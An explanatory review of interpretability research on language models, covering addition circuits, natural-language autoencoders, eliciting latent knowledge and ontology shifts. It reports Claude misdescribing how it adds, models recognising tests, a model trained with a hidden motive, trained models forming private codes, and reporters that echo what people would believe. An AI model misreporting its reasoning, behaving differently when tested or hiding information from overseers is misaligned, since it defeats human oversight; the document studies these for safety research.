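Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths at the same time to add 36 and 59. On one, features for numbers of about the right size led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which was also active in a bibliography, led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Like many people, it had memorised the sums of single digits, but nothing in the two paths corresponds to carrying.

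When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The features involved in producing 95 were the same as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Their tools don't capture everything in the model, so they can't completely rule out a hidden carrying step. But the two paths they found are enough to produce the answer without carrying, and neither appears in the model's explanation.

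Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how three other language models represent the numbers themselves. They found that the activation for a number *a* between 0 and 99 roughly follows the formula

$$\mathbf h_a\approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

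*C* is a fixed grid of numbers. Each pair of cosine and sine gives the position of a hand on one of four dials, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. The ten-mark dial shows the number's last digit, and the two-mark dial shows whether it is odd or even. The first term, *a*, grows steadily with the number, so the point rises as it goes round, tracing a helix.

To add two numbers, the model can turn each hand by the two amounts in succession:

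| Dial | Position for 36 | Position for 59 | Position after both turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 marks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 marks | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 marks | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 marks | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart. The marks on the ten-mark dial are 36 degrees apart, so a small error matters much less there. All four dials look the same for 95 and 195, but the part that grows steadily is larger for 195.

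Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by giving a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activation with a helix for the right one. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.2 points. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.3, and a different kind of curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. They also found that certain layers build the helix for the sum and later layers turn it into an answer.

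They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Their account may also be incomplete. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons, not with a single method. On three of five other tasks with numbers, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix worked less well than a general-purpose summary of the activations, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. The ten-mark dial contains the information that Claude's last-digit path needs, but we can't assume that Claude uses dials.

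### Unlike ours, but understandable

These models don't add the way people are taught to, but people can follow much of what they do and can predictably change the answer by changing the right feature. People can therefore understand a computation that is unlike their own, and they can do so without the model's help. This matters because Claude's own account would have led us to the wrong method.

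The models combine the steps in an unfamiliar way, but each step uses concepts that people already have, such as rough size, last digits and angles. Addition was also unusually easy to study, because the researchers could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and mathematicians had worked out the trigonometry centuries ago. If the models had relied on mathematics that nobody knew, Kantamneni and Tegmark would not have known which curve to try.

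## Can a network's internal states be put into ordinary language?

People have to label a sparse autoencoder's features themselves, and the Jacobian lens gives them only a ranked list of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that produces sentences, the natural-language autoencoder. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short passages of English, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic developed the tool and has used it to examine Claude models before release.

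If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must carry much of the same information. But the text may not be a faithful explanation, because some of its claims about the activation could still be false. Later researchers have tried to measure how often the claims are true.

### Training two models to translate

The method uses three copies of one language model. The first is the target model, which researchers want to understand and leave unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one token would normally go. The third, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a simple trained formula turns its last activation into an estimate of the original.

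Write **h** for the original activation, *z* for the verbalizer's text and *R*(*z*) for the rebuilt activation. Training tries to make the average squared distance between the two activations as small as possible:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert\mathbf h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

To make this loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, **h̄**:

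$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert\mathbf h-\bar{\mathbf h}\rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means the text was no help, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. At 0.75, the error is a quarter of what guessing the average would give.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model has never had to process an activation from its later layers as if it were a word. The researchers therefore started by training on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which read many pieces of text and listed the features of each that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the pair typically explained about 30 to 40% of the variance.

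In the next stage, reinforcement learning, nobody supplies a correct description. The verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor rebuilds it from that description, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that led to smaller errors. The reconstructor also learns to make better use of the descriptions. For three Claude models, the variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

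The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early experiments without the summaries, the text became garbled even though reconstruction improved. Starting from summaries and penalizing large departures from the verbalizer's initial way of writing seem to have kept the text in later versions understandable English.

### Asking questions instead

An activation oracle also puts activations into words, but it answers a specific question about them, such as what language a text is in. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to name the topic.

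Researchers can ask an oracle directly about whatever interests them, whereas a verbalizer might never mention it. But they can train an oracle only on questions they can answer, and they have to hope that it also works on the rest. The question can also suggest a likely answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

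A verbalizer can help when researchers don't know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in another language. In one case, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before the message contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. An oracle could have confirmed that the model represented the user as Russian, but only if someone had thought to ask.

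### Editing a planned rhyme

An accurate description of a model's internal state may have nothing to do with what the model does next. To test for a connection, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended "had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit.

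The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

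Adding a direction for "mouse" might make the model more likely to write that word, whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the verbalizer's text so that it described even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded. Changing the activation to match this edit made odd answers much more common, although the edit hadn't added the word "odd". But the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

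Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that experiments that edit a model's internal state connect that state to the model's choice. But they point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, since the edit might affect each of these in the same way.

### Finding what a model doesn't report

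Companies test AI systems in invented situations, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in Opus 4.6. They took activations from 50 random points in each response and described each in words. They counted a response as showing test awareness if a grading program found a sign of it in any of the 50 descriptions.

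Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the rate as 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. As the researchers expected, more realistic test questions tended to lower the rate, and so did changing the activations in a direction they had separately linked to not being tested.

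These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects anything. The rule that one description out of 50 is enough to count a response is arbitrary. On a test involving blackmail, the method missed awareness the model had expressed openly, because few of the 50 points fell near the relevant words.

Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looked would also be more common in tests and would weaken when someone made the prompt more realistic. The experiments therefore support the claim that the model somehow distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they don't establish that it has the concept of being tested.

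Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and asked an AI investigator to find it. With a verbalizer, the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the data that had produced the motive. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so it might have drawn some of the information from its own training rather than from the activations.

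A verbalizer can sometimes reveal information that a model has trouble using when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to guess the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model guessed more accurately from a verbalizer's descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable model may need other tests.

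### Right theme, wrong details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the target model was processing. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in descriptions of several nearby activations. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking important findings by other methods.

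Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. They used another language model to split each description into claims and check them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source or had no support in it.

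Yet the same descriptions contained a lot of useful information. A language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the source from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples shows how both results are possible. The source gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that someone's real name was coming up, but the names it gave, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, were all wrong.

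It is unclear whether more training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three other models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and checking methods, and either could explain the disagreement.

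All of these checks concern claims about the source text. Researchers can't look up whether a model was planning something, so they don't know how often claims about its internal processes are false.

### Do the details affect the reconstruction?

If false details made reconstruction worse, training should gradually remove them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of ordinary web text. He changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction score fell:

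$$\Delta(c)=s(z)-s(z_{\neg c})$$

Here *s* is the score, *z* is the original description and *z*<sub>¬c</sub> is the description with only claim *c* changed. The score runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect reconstruction, and the original descriptions averaged 0.84. Dingeto counted the reconstruction as depending on a claim if changing that claim lowered the score by more than a chosen threshold.

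| Threshold | Claims on which the reconstruction detectably depended |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related check, when a topic was known to be present, the test detected it only 28% of the time. But reconstruction also survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the important words, so it seems to rely mostly on the general subject. This may be partly because the activations lacked many of the details the verbalizer would have needed, since probes recovered specific facts from them only about a third as accurately as the general subject.

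*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes two abilities that a good reconstruction score may not separate. Identification is matching a description to the activation it belongs to, while discrimination is telling true from false descriptions of the same activation.

To test both, he had the reconstructor rebuild an activation from each candidate description, then chose the description whose rebuilt activation was closest in direction to the real one. In 40 conversations, this method chose the verbalizer's original description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It chose the original over versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 60.2% figure comes from 35 conversations and one trained pair, and its 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes 50%, so the result is compatible with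 chance.

In one conversation, Denamganaï changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left everything else alone. The average effects of different changes show why the reconstructor barely noticed such edits. Its rebuilt activations already missed the real ones by about 22 degrees, and each change added to that error:

| Text given to the reconstructor | Average extra error |
|---|---|
| Original with one false claim | 0.06° |
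| Light rewording with every claim preserved | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

On average, then, a false claim in nearly the original words did less damage than the same claims in different words.

Denamganaï's test assumes that the verbalizer's original descriptions are true. But Lek and colleagues found no support for 93% of the claims from a released verbalizer for the same target model. If many of the original claims in Denamganaï's test were also false, some of his comparisons were between two false descriptions, which would push the result towards 50%. Dingeto's test doesn't depend on this assumption, since it measures only whether changing a claim affects the reconstruction. Together, the two tests give good reason not to treat a high reconstruction score as evidence for any particular detail.

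### Why the training allows false claims

The loss compares an original activation with its reconstruction. It rewards a description for containing whatever helps the reconstructor find the right activation, but does not test whether a false description would have worked equally well. A friend asked to find "the woman in the green coat who is waiting for her brother" may find her by the coat even if she has no brother, so finding her does not confirm the rest of the description.

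Šekrst and Geld give a similar example for activations. A description of a state might include both the words it responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to rebuild the activation, the claim can be false or missing without affecting the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim usually damaged reconstruction more than removing a false one, and that removing irrelevant false claims did the least damage. But the differences were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. A false claim about the right subject may help reconstruction more than omitting the subject, so training can reward it.

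A better way to test a claim about what an activation does is to change the activation and observe the model's behaviour, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Texas features. The rhyme experiment tests a verbalizer's text this way, but researchers have to design such an experiment for each claim.

A successful reconstruction shows that the text carries enough information to recover much of the activation. But the reconstructor might use a word in a way that no human reader would guess, so anyone who wants to understand the model also needs to know how the reconstructor uses the words.

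### Private codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor learn together, so they can develop conventions of their own. Suppose the verbalizer happens to mention blue doors more often when a story takes place at night. The reconstructor can learn to treat "blue door" as a sign of night, which improves its score. Training then rewards the verbalizer for mentioning a blue door when a story takes place at night, even if the story has no door. A person would read a fluent but false description, from which the reconstructor would correctly infer that the story takes place at night.

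Dingeto found codes of this kind in all five runs of an experiment with artificial texts. He generated each text by filling the blanks in a template, so he knew which details were true. In every run, the reconstruction depended on some details that were usually false. One code used a detail that appeared in the text after the point where the activation was taken, so the activation couldn't have contained it.

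He exposed the codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The original reconstruction depended on between 53% and 89% of the details involved in codes, while the new one depended on between 8% and 23%. The new reconstructor still used true details, so it wasn't simply worse at the task.

Released systems show much less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. When Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions, the typical rewording moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as switching to another conversation's description would. Shuffling the words had about seven times the effect of a typical rewording, and a few rewordings did much more damage than the rest for no apparent reason. The false details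 in these systems' descriptions therefore seem to come mostly from a lack of pressure to be accurate, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that much longer training could eventually produce private codes.

### Rewarding more of what a description conveys

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor's having to make a single guess. Suppose all activations have length 1, and let **μ** be the average of those that fit a description. The smallest possible expected loss for that description is

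$$2-2\,\lVert\boldsymbol\mu\rVert$$

Suppose there are only four possible activations, which point north, south, east and west. The description "east or west" rules out half of them. But east and west cancel out, so **μ** is zero and the loss is 2, the same as with no description. The loss therefore does not reward the verbalizer for information that a person would find useful.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

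$$\mathbf x=a\,\mathbf h+b\,\boldsymbol\epsilon$$

Here **ε** is random noise, and *a* and *b* set how much of the original remains. Suppose the true activation points east, but noise has moved the copy halfway towards north. Without a description, the reconstructor can't determine whether the original pointed east or north. The description "east or west" now rules out north, so it improves the reconstruction and the verbalizer gets credit for it. Training repeats this with many amounts of noise.

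Lek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three models. The table gives the share of claims that had no support in the source or contradicted it.

| Target model | Ordinary training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for identifying properties of the source text. They became slightly worse for predicting how two of the three models would respond to a request, and slightly better for the third. Most claims still lacked support, which isn't surprising, because the new reward, like the old one, doesn't depend on whether the source supports them.

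Bazzani and Mossing did add such a check. In a short final stage of training, they used another language model to check the verbalizer's claims against the text, rewarding those it could confirm and penalising false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When the researchers had tried the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer had avoided mistakes by becoming vague. For instance, instead of an event for a university's Korean language programme, it described an "academic event or presentation announcement". The reward also doesn't cover claims about the model's internal processes, because the other model couldn't check them.

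They also gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and a summary of activations from earlier in the text. Together, the changes improved results on most of their tests. One exception was a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. That depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and a single activation may contain little information about that.

More training didn't always help either. Results on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Researchers who used the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training would have missed this decline.

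### Training the target model

Dingeto's solution is to change the target model, so that chosen information is easier to read from its activations. His method, RECAP, adds small predictors that try to read this information while the model is learning to predict text. Training reduces both kinds of error together:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{reading}}$$

The weight *w* sets how much the second kind counts. In the artificial texts, new verbalizers then described the chosen details correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared.

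The results were weaker with Pythia-160M, a very small language model that had learned from real text. Dingeto trained it to track whether particular words had appeared recently. New probes could read this information well, and the training did little or no measurable harm to the model's text predictions. But only about 45% of the words that a verbalizer reported as present had actually appeared recently, compared with 6% without RECAP. So even when probes can read information in an activation, a verbalizer may not put it into words.

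RECAP covers only information that developers choose in advance, and ordinary further training soon erodes it unless they keep maintaining it. The model may also store the information without using it. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the model's behaviour barely changed. This approach could help people check for concepts they already care about, but it wouldn't show which other concepts the model relies on.

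### When the words don't exist

Unlike the Jacobian lens, a verbalizer can combine familiar words to describe something that has no name. But its training starts with summaries that use ordinary vocabulary to list the features another language model predicted would matter, so the verbalizer begins with a strong tendency to describe things in familiar ways.

The best descriptions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Alien concepts could account for some of that, but so could imperfect training, details that don't fit in a short text, or variation that hardly affects the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can use information it can't put into words. For instance, a model secretly trained to misbehave after a certain signal may be unable to name the signal, even if other tools can detect it.

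Researchers could investigate this by training a network to sort objects by an invented rule that has no short name in any language. They could confirm with a probe that the network's activations reflect the rule, then give people only the verbalizer's descriptions. If people could then sort new objects correctly, the descriptions would have conveyed a concept that was new to them. If people couldn't, but the reconstructor still rebuilt the activations accurately, the descriptions would contain information about the rule in a form that people couldn't use.

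## Would a translator report what the machine represents or what people would believe?

A verbalizer's descriptions can be false partly because its basic training never checks whether they are true. Developers could avoid that problem by training a system only on questions with answers that people know to be correct. But the system might then learn to say what people would believe, which is wrong whenever something fools them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a system to report facts that it represents but people can't observe.

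### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI system that runs a vault to protect a diamond. The vault has so many devices that people can't follow most of the system's plans, but they can watch the room through a camera. The system chooses a plan in three steps:

1. A trained network, the predictor, takes the camera's view so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show.
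2. A model trained on human judgements rates how good the predicted video looks.
3. The system carries out the plan with the best rating.

A plan that put a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the camera would get a good rating even if a thief then took the diamond. But the predictor has to account for the picture to predict the video, so its activations probably contain the information that the camera is misleading. Developers could therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answered harder questions honestly.

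This training might produce a reporter that is a direct translator, which bases its answers on what the predictor represents about the room, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the plan and the predicted video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people supply the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Still there | Still there | Yes |
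| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the camera, then takes the diamond | An obvious photograph | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief installs a flawless fake image, then takes the diamond | The diamond | Gone | Still there | No |

The two reporters give different answers only for the flawless fake, where people can't supply the right answer. Both are correct on every other example, so they have the same training loss, and those examples can't determine which one training produces. If people labelled the fake anyway, they would get it wrong, and training would favour the human simulator because it makes the same mistake. More cameras would expose some tricks, but a more capable system might find plans that fooled those cameras too.

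### When the machine has no concept of a diamond

Translation is fairly easy if the two ontologies are closely related. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The reporter can find the points where the diamond is and check which of these places contains them.

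But a predictor might have no variable for the diamond, or for any solid object. It might represent the room as fields or atoms, so that "the diamond is still there" corresponds to a complicated pattern across millions of variables. It might also use broader concepts than ours, and forecast what a society will do without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier differences, where the machine's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and have no short explanation. Their term for finding how a machine's model of the world corresponds to the human one is ontology identification.

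The human simulator can be easier to learn than the direct translator when the predictor's concepts differ greatly from human ones. The simulator needs a model of how people interpret videos, which doesn't have to grow with the predictor. The translator needs rules connecting the predictor's variables to human concepts, and it may need longer rules as the predictor grows more complex. Suppose that simulating a person takes a million parameters, while translation takes 100,000 for a small predictor and ten million for a large one. If training favoured the simpler reporter, it would produce the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the large one.

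Translation may be easier for today's language models than in this case, because they learn from human writing and researchers have found many familiar concepts in their activations. But they also learn a lot from that writing about what people believe, which should make it easier to simulate people.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by proposing a way to train the reporter and then looking for a situation where it would fail. The situation only has to be possible, because they want a method that works whatever the predictor has learned.

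One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video. The operator knows that the diamond is gone, even though other people would be fooled. A direct translator would get these examples right, but a reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer would not.

The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more careful viewer. It checks for every way of hacking the camera that people could think of, so it detects any trick a human operator might use. But it is still a human simulator, so it would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, and the operators could then use cleverer tricks. But ordinary training might discover useful patterns much more efficiently than people and their assistants could explain them, so the predictor could still use patterns that people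 don't understand.

Another proposal relies on the order of the predictor's computation. To predict the video, the predictor may represent the theft before it represents what the camera will show. A direct translator could answer as soon as the predictor had represented the theft, but a human simulator would have to wait until it had represented the video. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for using activations that take a lot of computation to reach. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, so that it couldn't repeat the predictor's work.

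This approach fails if the predictor can determine what people will believe before it can determine what will happen. Imagine a thief who rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that viewers will think the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stopped as soon as it had established either that the diamond was safe or that people would believe so could answer earlier than a direct translator. If that shortcut ever saved time during training, the penalty could favour the wrong reporter.

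These counterexamples show that neither remedy is guaranteed to work, though either might work on real networks. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method would work even in the worst case.

### Probes for truth and probes for belief

Researchers can study a simpler version of the problem by making a model give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes could often still read the correct answer from the middle layers, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks the right one.

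But a probe's training examples can be ambiguous in the same way as the vault's. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes trained only in situations where a model should answer truthfully. The true answer and the required answer are always the same in those situations, so a probe could be tracking either. When a task requires a false answer to a yes-or-no question, a probe that tracks the required answer will rank false answers above true ones.

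The paper scores probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models, the average AUC fell to 0.376 outside the domain the probes were trained on. The activations still encoded the truth in a form a simple probe could read. Adding examples in which the truth and the required answer differ can separate the two, but researchers must know the truth themselves to do this.

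Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and human belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish claims that people of a past era believed from other false claims. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a truth probe. If this holds more widely, a model may contain the information that a direct translator and a human simulator would each need. But the paper cautions that its truth probe might track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether it is true.

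Truth probes also depend on human knowledge. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the statement that Bissau is in Congo. We can check a map and label it false, but we don't know how the model would label it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such probes probably detect claims that are both true and widely accepted. So we don't know what they would detect in a system that represented facts no person knew.

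A direct translator has to report what the model represents, even when the model is mistaken. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that some truth probes already do something like this. The probes' readings of a model's wrong answers helped predict whether the model would later retract those answers, which suggests the probes were detecting the model's own judgement.

### Telling the model who is judging

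*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make a model's answers more honest by telling the model how reliable its feedback is. During training, each example comes with a description of the evaluator. When the model is later used, it is told that its evaluator is better than any described in training.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether someone's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing with it. The model also received a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed, which corresponded to *s*. The researchers trained the model with values of *s* from 0.5 to 1.5, then tested it with a description corresponding to *s* = 0.

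| Training | Wrong answers the model accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Results differed greatly between runs, which the averages don't show. Six of the nine runs with correct descriptions learned to adjust to the evaluator, while the other three kept agreeing with wrong answers.

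The result is encouraging, but the task was much easier than the vault. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer, so training partly rewarded honesty. The researchers could do this because they knew the sums. In the vault, nobody can reward a reporter for detecting a flawless fake. A model told to expect a perfect evaluator might also imitate an unusually careful person, which is the same loophole that defeated the trusted operator.

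### What happens to a goal when the ontology changes?

A change of ontology can disrupt a system's goals as well as its reports. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer determines which states of the room are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

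His solution is to translate each state in the new ontology into the old one and value it accordingly. The translation, φ, can be uncertain. If φ(*o* | *s*) is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *o*, and *U*<sub>0</sub> is the old goal, the new goal is

$$U_1(s)=\sum_o \phi(o\mid s)\,U_0(o)$$

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a translation in the other direction, written φ<sup>−1</sup> although it need not be an exact inverse. The two should make the ontologies agree about what each action does and what the agent will see:

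$$T_1^x\approx\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi,\qquad A_1\approx A_0\,\phi$$

*T*<sup>x</sup> is a table of how action *x* changes the state, and *A* is a table of what the agent sees in each state. The condition on the left compares predicting an action's result directly in the new ontology with translating the state into the old ontology, predicting the result there and translating back. Matching conditions use the old ontology's predictions as the standard. A program starts from random translations and adjusts them to reduce the total disagreement, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

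De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs was:

| Position in the new ontology | Corresponding position in the old one | Value for the agent |
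|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would expect. The translation would be less satisfying if the agent's goal had been to stand in the old position 2. The new position 2 would then have a value of 1 and the middle position about 0.5, and it isn't obvious that anyone who set the original goal would want that.

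De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The corridor has no misleading sensors, since the agent can always see when it has reached an end. If an old ontology had no state for "the diamond is gone but the camera shows it", this method might translate that state as "the diamond is there", because the camera readings match.

### What human values refer to

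John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a similar difficulty in giving human values to a machine. People care about things such as trees and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their world-models, and they want these things to actually be a certain way, not just look that way. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy, even though they will never find out.

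Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but people notice it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. People rank those worlds low, so the system infers that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It has learned which worlds look good to people, much as a human simulator learns which answers look right to them.

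To do better, the system must work out which things in the world the variables in people's heads refer to. Sometimes they refer to nothing. For example, a person may care about the happiness of ghosts, but nobody can make ghosts happier if they don't exist. Wentworth concludes that the system will repeat people's mistakes about the world if it uses the human world-model, but that a better model may not include the things people value.

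Our values could still be useful when our model of the world is wrong. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, very different minds would still recognise things such as trees, and natural latents might provide the link Wentworth is looking for. Machines could also do things we have no concepts for, but many of these would matter to us only through effects we understand, such as someone becoming ill.

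The harder cases arise when an important belief turns out to be false. For example, people might justify most of their moral rules by saying that the rules make their ancestors happy. If they stopped believing that their ancestors could still feel anything, they might abandon the rules, keep them for other reasons, or reinterpret "making ancestors happy" as honouring their memory. A formula like de Blanc's doesn't determine which response is right. An AI system helping them would need to know how they wanted to revise their values, which is partly a question about values.

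### Could a finite set of human answers be enough?

The same difficulty leads to an argument that nobody can fully automate ontology identification. Imagine a method that takes human answers to a limited set of easy cases, along with a trained predictor, and produces a reporter with two guarantees:

- It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no".
- It correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

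Since every "yes" is reliable, we could add the new cases to the easy set and run the method again. As long as we could always find a predictor containing the information needed for the next round, the set would stop growing only once it covered every case. A method guaranteed to go slightly beyond human answers would then seem to give us unlimited knowledge of how to apply human concepts.

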